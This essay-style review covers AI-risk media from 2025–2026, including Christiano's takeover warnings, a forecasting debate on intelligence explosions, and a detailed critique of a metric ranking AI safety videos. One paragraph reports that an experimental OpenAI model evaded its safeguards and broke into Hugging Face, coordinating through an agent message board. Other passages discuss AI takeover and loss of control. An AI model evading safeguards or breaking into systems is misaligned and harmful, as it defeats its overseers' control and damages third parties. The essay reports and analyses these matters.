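Christiano had given the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. In the first he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was an AI accident. He also spoke of "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. The short timescale he gave on the podcast was therefore not new, and it predated the lectures too. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on 9 September, warned of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

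Most of the general press coverage came from the lectures. Newsweek published Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026) on 12 November, and Forbes Australia published Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) two days later, both before Patel's episode was out. Later that month Anderson Cooper interviewed Christiano on television. According to Hopkins's *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (2026), Cooper opened by reading Christiano a line he had said in Toronto about what most people in the room would die of.

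The discussion that followed the podcast was narrower and more detailed. Constantin reported the security argument and the proposed pause, and Mowshowitz went through the episode chapter by chapter. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, provided something rarer, one listener's account of a change in his own beliefs. He was already worried and had begun to expect transformative AI sooner, and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) he wrote that the episode "adds further fuel" to that shift. He gave Christiano's credentials as one reason to take the assessment seriously.

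The interview may have put some pressure on Anthropic to slow down, but the dates don't support a stronger claim. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the passage on LessWrong. The delay resembles part of what Christiano had asked for a fortnight earlier, but it ran from November to January, so Anthropic may have decided on it before the episode. Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). LessWrong readers were already arguing about whether one company should pause alone when *Against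 strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) appeared on 3 November. And Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and disputes.

### Two forecasters and one probability

Eleven days after the Christiano episode, Patel brought together Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two had reached different conclusions, and Patel expected a debate, but he wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on much more than he had thought they would.

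They disagreed mainly about what Erdil called the software-only singularity, in which AI does the research while computing power and the supply of real-world data stay roughly fixed. The AI finds ways to use those resources more efficiently, which makes it a better researcher, which leads to further gains. If efficiency improves by many orders of magnitude before this loop stops, the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to expect this and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected many current weaknesses, such as the amount of data that models need, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

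Converting their probabilities to odds shows how far apart they are. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is 1 to 4. Someone who starts at Erdil's upper figure of 20% would move to 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. Starting from his lower figure of 10%, they would need evidence nine times as likely. A year of watching whether AI research speeds up could plausibly provide evidence that strong.

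Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless the companies slowed down substantially. Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought that even the lower probability called for a serious plan, and that antagonising China was a mistake if superintelligence would require a treaty. They disagreed about how well much more powerful AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it was that current ones are mostly pleasant. Erdil also thought it was too early to pause.

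The two made predictions for 2027, some of which listeners will be able to check. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He is a sceptic only by the standards of this conversation, in which nobody represented the view that the whole idea of an intelligence explosion is confused. The gap between the two speakers is narrow partly because that view was missing.

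### A host with a forecast of his own

Patel is no longer a neutral host, and may never have been one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), released three days before the Kokotajlo and Erdil episode, he defended his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop Christiano and Erdil had discussed, in which AI speeds up AI research.

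Patel's argument depends on how easily AI research can be scored. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and he thinks much of AI research is like that. A developer can measure how well a new model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel doesn't claim that current systems are general, and he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He imagines AI researchers compressing the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, with broadly capable systems at the end.

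Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat, and that Patel had assumed AI would automate the supply of data. He replied partly with a study he had funded. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The gains in data came mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers work on without expertise in other fields. The study answers Wu's point about data reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer to her point about measures, because a model could improve on every test Patel lists and still lack abilities that nobody has learned to test.

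By December Patel was also recommending policy. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, of perhaps 60 days, before a company may use a new model to train its successor. Patel wanted the clock to start only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that a company that isn't confident enough in a model to release it certainly shouldn't let it build the next one.

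Having views makes Patel a better-informed interviewer, and publishing them lets listeners take them into account. They become a drawback when a guest shares his premise. Christiano needed someone to argue against him about the likelihood of an explosion, but Patel expects one within four years. Inviting Erdil was a good remedy, but only for people who heard both episodes.

### Objections, and podcasts on the other side

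Critics have long complained that shows like Patel's are too friendly to technology leaders and let them ramble where a newspaper reporter would interrupt, a criticism Pillay mentioned in TIME. Paoletta complains instead that Patel is more curious about machines than about the people they affect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lawmakers called for investigations. Patel, in a monologue, compared the agents' makeshift message board to Philip II of Macedon's assembly of an army. He also interviewed Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR, about the incident. But a show can be excellent at explaining how an AI escaped and still neglect the question of who should be liable, which, as Paoletta rightly says, matters to far more people.

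Joe Wilkins attacked the guest instead, asking in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026) why anyone who believes such things would help run OpenAI. Christiano had already said in September that he joined to strengthen safety oversight and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify. His interview would be very odd company messaging, since he wants OpenAI to stop improving its algorithms and says its security is poor. Paoletta has a clearer example in *TBPN*, a technology talk show that OpenAI bought in the spring for more than $100 million.

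The worry about speculation is harder to dismiss, because an estimate can easily be repeated without its conditions. In Toronto, Christiano had described "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast as they can. Wells reported this as a risk over three years, and Wilkins told readers it was about the next year or so. A careful reader can at least use the long recording to find out what Christiano meant.

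The format works equally well for people who think the danger is invented. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later four venture capitalists released an episode of their podcast *All-In* called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One of them, David Sacks, said Coxon had offered no new evidence and that it was "all just vibes". Another wondered whether Coxon was part of a wider plot.

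Ed Zitron has no sympathy for the venture capitalists either. On his podcast *Better Offline* he argues that generative AI costs too much and achieves too little, and he treats talk of superintelligence as marketing for it. Hundreds of new mathematical results in a month make it hard to maintain that it achieves too little. His argument about cost is more plausible, and it is close to the question about revenue that Patel didn't ask Christiano until the last twenty minutes of their interview.

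## Audience size against depth: the 2025 cost-effectiveness estimate

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, ranks about ten AI safety video channels by the attention they get per dollar. Chen wrote in the newsletter of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable work, that some of its most popular projects had been AI safety videos and that he wanted better estimates of their impact. Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, wrote the analysis. He modeled it on the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can put in their own assumptions. Of the four shows described so far, only the FLI Podcast was on the list.

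### The formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by cost gives QAVM per dollar. The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching, and the other three are scores the evaluator chooses.

Qa measures the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world scores 1, and someone with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their career, scores higher. Abramovitch expected most audiences to score between 1 and 10, with 0.1 and 100 as the usual limits. He gave every channel at least 2 because people with internet access and time to watch videos are better placed than the global average.

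Qf is fidelity, or how well the message gets across. An average video by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety explainers for about ten years, scores 1. Another video scores 0.25 if you would trade four minutes of it for one minute of Miles's. Scores normally range from 0.01 to 10.

Qm measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from -1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take AI safety jobs, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would score the call to pause at 0.5. Two evaluators with different politics should therefore get different rankings from the same data. Qm also overlaps a little with the fidelity score, because Abramovitch's definition of fidelity includes how important the message is.

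Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video, a figure based on conversations with creators, and used creators' own records when they sent them. He included unpaid work in the costs, valued at a market salary, and subtracted any income from adverts and sponsors.

The estimate put good channels at about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advert would also buy about 8, or 24 with the audience score tripled because most viewers are American. The figures for these alternatives exclude production costs.

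The best value came from two channels that earn money, AI Species and the Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Abramovitch concluded that long podcasts and very short clips were worse value. But the Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast, and it ranks high partly because he subtracted revenue from costs. He put its costs over two years at $750,000 and its income at $500,000. Dividing by the remaining $250,000 instead of the full cost triples its score, and a show that broke even would score infinity. He acknowledged that this "somewhat breaks" his formulas. Subtracting revenue makes sense for a donor, who needn't fund a show that supports itself, but the resulting score is weak evidence of whether interviews inform people efficiently.

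### How the audience score decides the ranking

Two invented videos show how much depends on the scores. Suppose each cost $20,000 and both score 1 for fidelity and alignment.

| | Two-hour interview | 20-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share watched | 12% | 40% |
| Minutes watched | 1.44 million | 4 million |
| Minutes per dollar | 72 | 200 |
| Audience score | 10 | 1 |
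| QAVM per dollar | 720 | 200 |

The short video is far ahead of the interview on minutes but far behind after the adjustment. The interview moves ahead once its audience scores more than about 2.8 times as high as the video's, a small difference on a scale that normally runs from 0.1 to 100. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about who is listening, which can't be made from view counts.

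Abramovitch had a little evidence for his judgements. He asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips as The Inside View, objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. The three people's career choices are better evidence than name recognition, but nobody asked how many of Miles's other viewers had changed jobs.

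Abramovitch gave the interviews on Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined quality score of 0.2, while Trazzi himself gave them 2.7, more than 13 times higher. Trazzi pointed out that the Cognitive Revolution had republished one of his interviews, yet scored 12 times as high as his channel. A twelvefold gap is hard to believe, even though the same interview can reach a better audience on another channel. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda also found 0.2 unreasonable, since he would have guessed that many viewers of such a niche channel were already interested in the subject.

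### Disputed data

Trazzi had a stake in the ranking, but several of his corrections to the data were serious. Abramovitch had credited the FLI Podcast with 17 million views for $500,000. Trazzi found that the 17 million views covered the Future of Life Institute's whole YouTube channel, including about 12 million for three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast's playlist had about 1 million.

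Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel. He said the institute hadn't replied to him and that he hoped to update the figure when it did. No such update appears in the public discussion. The authors did raise the cost of Rational Animations to $4.4 million after the channel confirmed its spending, and by 27 September they had added *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence, though without quality scores.

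The FLI error inflated the podcast's rank when Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. He had the podcast tied with AI Species for third place, at 35, but with 1 million views it would get 2 and come ninth out of ten. The drop in minutes per dollar is probably smaller, because interviews tend to be longer than campaign films. If episodes average 70 minutes and people watch 12% of them, the podcast gets about 17 minutes per dollar, which is still twice what YouTube advertising gets. The $500,000 figure is also uncertain, as Trazzi could only guess that it covered five years at $100,000 a year.

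The 12% also comes from Trazzi. It was the average share watched of his most viewed podcasts, compared with about 40% for a good 12-minute video. A flat 33% therefore favours long recordings. Applied to both invented recordings, it would give the interview 3.96 million minutes and the short video 3.3 million, putting the interview ahead before anyone scores the audience. Abramovitch replied that he had started to estimate the share watched according to video length, but stopped when creators began sending him real figures. That was sensible, but the resulting ranking mixed real figures with guesses.

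Trazzi also suspected that some of the podcasts had bought many of their views. He gave the example of an episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes, and thought an audience that had found the video unaided would have left 20 to 40 times as many likes. Abramovitch and Chen answered that advertising is a legitimate way to reach people and that its price is already in the costs. That answer works if the viewing time is measured, but fails badly if it is assumed. By their own figures, an advert buys a view of about 15 seconds for 3 cents, or about 8 minutes per dollar. If the video is a two-hour interview, assuming that viewers watch 33% of it counts each view as 40 minutes, which raises the estimate to more than 1,300 minutes per dollar. Nanda added that he would be "pretty shocked" if adverts reached equally good people, and Chen agreed that by default they don't.

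The estimate left out audio, and including it would favour the podcasts. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube, and Abramovitch planned to analyse audio next. YouTube supplied only a fifth of the 80,000 Hours Podcast's listening time in 2024. For a show like that, cutting the share watched from 33% to 12% removes nearly two thirds of the YouTube minutes, but counting the other platforms multiplies the remainder by five, which gives about 80% more minutes than the original method did. The estimate may therefore have been too low for podcasts with a large audio audience, even though its watch percentage was too high.

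Miles said in the comments that the estimate of his cost-effectiveness was too low by a factor of 12 to 15. It used $1 million in costs and about 32 million minutes. He put his funding at roughly $300,000 and his minutes at up to 144 million, most of them from his appearances on Computerphile, a separate computer science channel. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which accounts for some of the difference between the estimates but not for the difference in minutes.

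Chen defended publishing early, saying that the two of them had only about a quarter of a full-time job to give to the project and that waiting for everyone's feedback would have delayed it too long. They also said the estimate shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Publishing brought in corrections that private work might have missed, but I wouldn't use the ranking to choose between two channels. It also leaves out the channels that failed, as Jamie Harris pointed out, and a funder deciding whether to back a new podcast needs to know how often new podcasts fail.

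### Should Dwarkesh Patel count?

The estimate leaves out Patel's show, the most famous one. Chen wanted to include it because Patel's channel reaches important people, and he expected a few outlets to account for most of the media's influence. Abramovitch thought very few of Patel's videos counted as AI safety, and nobody in his informal survey had named Patel as an AI safety YouTuber.

Abramovitch and Harris didn't disagree about who listens to Patel. Abramovitch wrote that Patel has "a very high audience quality", with billionaires and talented students among his viewers, and that his sponsors pay accordingly. Harris asked why the estimate couldn't include Patel and let the quality scores account for the rest. It could have counted only the relevant episodes, or given the whole channel a low score for alignment of message.

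I think Harris was right. A survey about "AI safety YouTubers" is a poor way to find shows that bring the subject to people who came for something else, and those people may be the most useful to reach. Revenue would still have been a problem, because if Patel's sponsors cover his costs, the formula divides by zero or a negative number. His minutes would have had to be reported separately, or his income included some other way.

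### Minutes or actions

A commenter called lilly questioned using minutes of watching as the unit. Health economists count years of healthy life because those years matter in themselves, whereas a minute of watching matters only if it leads to something. Counting minutes is like counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

Jeff Kaufman objected that he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the second adds up to more minutes, because a good speaker puts the most important things first. He added that short clips scored poorly because of the metric chosen. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that trade, but was fairly sure he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to the 100 million. His answers imply that an hour-long view is worth somewhere between 17 and 25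 two-minute views. Counting minutes gives 30, while the logarithm of minutes watched, which Dickens suggested using, gives about 6. Abramovitch's answers are therefore fairly close to his own formula, but someone who shares Dickens's view should give long interviews much less credit than the formula does.

Average watching time also doesn't show how many viewers hear the whole argument. In the hypothetical interview, viewers watch an average of 12% of two hours, or just over 14 minutes. All 100,000 could leave after about 14 minutes, or 12,000 could watch to the end while the rest leave at once. The formula treats these outcomes as equal, though only in the second does anyone hear the whole conversation.

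In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed counting the actions viewers take. His best example was a video in which Siliconversations, a small channel, urged viewers to email their representatives through a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from 80,000 views or fewer, at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi understood from the people involved that a Rational Animations video made with ControlAI produced many fewer emails from 1.4 million views. He thought this was because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking for emails, while a general video about AI risk leaves the request to a link.

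He wanted to multiply views by the quality scores and by the share of viewers who act, but he saw that this would favor content that asks for easier actions, because an email takes seconds and a career change can take years. He preferred to compare content that serves the same purpose: short clips as introductions, campaign videos as prompts to act, and technical podcasts mainly as information for people already in the field.

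### A film for millions

The best contrast with the long interview is *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a 34-minute film that 80,000 Hours released in July 2025 on its documentary channel, AI in Context. Presented by Aric Floyd, it dramatises the *AI 2027* scenario. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. Her *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) reports 8.9 million by December, and the film passed 10 million the following March.

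By December, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the channel's first film, on *AI 2027*, nearly four times as long as they spent on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in all of 2024. The film cost around $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The channel's second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", got 2.7 million views, so the first film's success was clearly not pure luck. It was partly due to the appeal of the subject, though, since the BBC also had an unusual hit with *AI 2027*.

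No interview in this field has attracted attention nearly as cheaply as the film, but the value of that attention is much less clear. Messinger guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. Film viewers are less likely than the site's readers to be the people the charity wants to reach, and probably less engaged, but they are also less likely to have found the charity anyway. 80,000 Hours counted about 157,000 hours of reading on its site in 2024. At that rate, the film was worth between 11 days and three years of reading on the site. Even at the low end, the film would cost only about $33 per equivalent hour of reading, which Messinger considered cheap by the charity's standards.

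The case for reach is that most people have never heard the argument. Matt Brooks, another commenter, thought almost nobody acts because of a single video, but that even a clip of under a minute can make the idea familiar and lead YouTube or TikTok to recommend more on the subject. He thought most people who choose a half-hour video on AI risk already agree. Broad awareness could matter a great deal for passing legislation, because politicians respond to voters. It matters less for hiring researchers, and 80,000 Hours had already found that its adverts weren't bringing in promising users cheaply enough.

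The case for depth begins with the fact that some listeners matter much more than others. Abramovitch suggested that an audience of only the US president might score as high as a billion. On that scale, one minute of the president's attention is worth about 12 times all the hours people had spent on the film, if its viewers score 1. Although the number is fanciful, a handful of listeners could account for most of a podcast's value, and an average score would be almost useless unless someone knew who those listeners were.

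Depth also gives people time to understand an argument well enough to use it. Abramovitch thought people often need one to three years of engagement before a major career change. The film was better at making a scenario vivid than at showing how likely it was. Some viewers called it too speculative, and Messinger reported a critique by Matt Reardon that it didn't really make an argument. In the AXRP interview on the same scenario, Eli Lifland gave his probability for the particular goals of its AIs. An interview can also be useful to its guest. Chen said that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, got his views on record and had space to think about what to do by appearing on the podcast *Doom Debates*, whether or not many people watched.

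In practice the two forms support each other. Trazzi first learned about *AI 2027* from Patel's interview with two of its authors, then read the scenario, and only later watched the films, which made it feel more concrete. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for five hours and used selections in a film about the book (Messinger and Floyd 2026, *New Video*). Messinger and Floyd also interviewed Patel for the film. A long conversation with a small audience can therefore supply material for a film that millions watch, and the conversation's own view count would not include that contribution.

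### Has anyone measured changed minds?

The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, told Abramovitch and Chen that it surveys people exposed to its work. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and the change persisted. The organisation estimated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people. The survey result is much more informative than a view count. The 1.8 million figure is less reliable because it is based mostly on circulation figures, which the founder admitted might be too high, and because people read a newspaper less attentively than they read something for a survey.

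Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, asks people before and after his AI workshops how important the AI revolution is. The share comparing it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%, but people who have just attended his workshop may give the answer they think he wants. Percy also cited peer-reviewed research on his interactive resuscitation course, in which learners did 29% better than a face-to-face group when tested six months later. That is the right kind of test, but it covered a different subject and used a format that makes viewers take part.

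No published controlled study appears to have tested how a long interview about AI risk affects listeners' beliefs or knowledge. The film team has no such evidence either. When a reader asked what the films were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team hadn't settled on a final measure, "so we don't know how much impact we're having!" Jacob Peacock, who has worked on studies of factory-farming documentaries, asked whether the team had tested the later film on audiences and worried that it was too technical for the general public.

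That film would be a good place to start. Dickens has asked for the full Soares interview. If 80,000 Hours released it, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the film, the five-hour recording or neither, and test a month later what they remembered, what they believed and whether they had done anything about it. The results would have to include people who gave up on the recording after 20 minutes, since there would probably be many of them.
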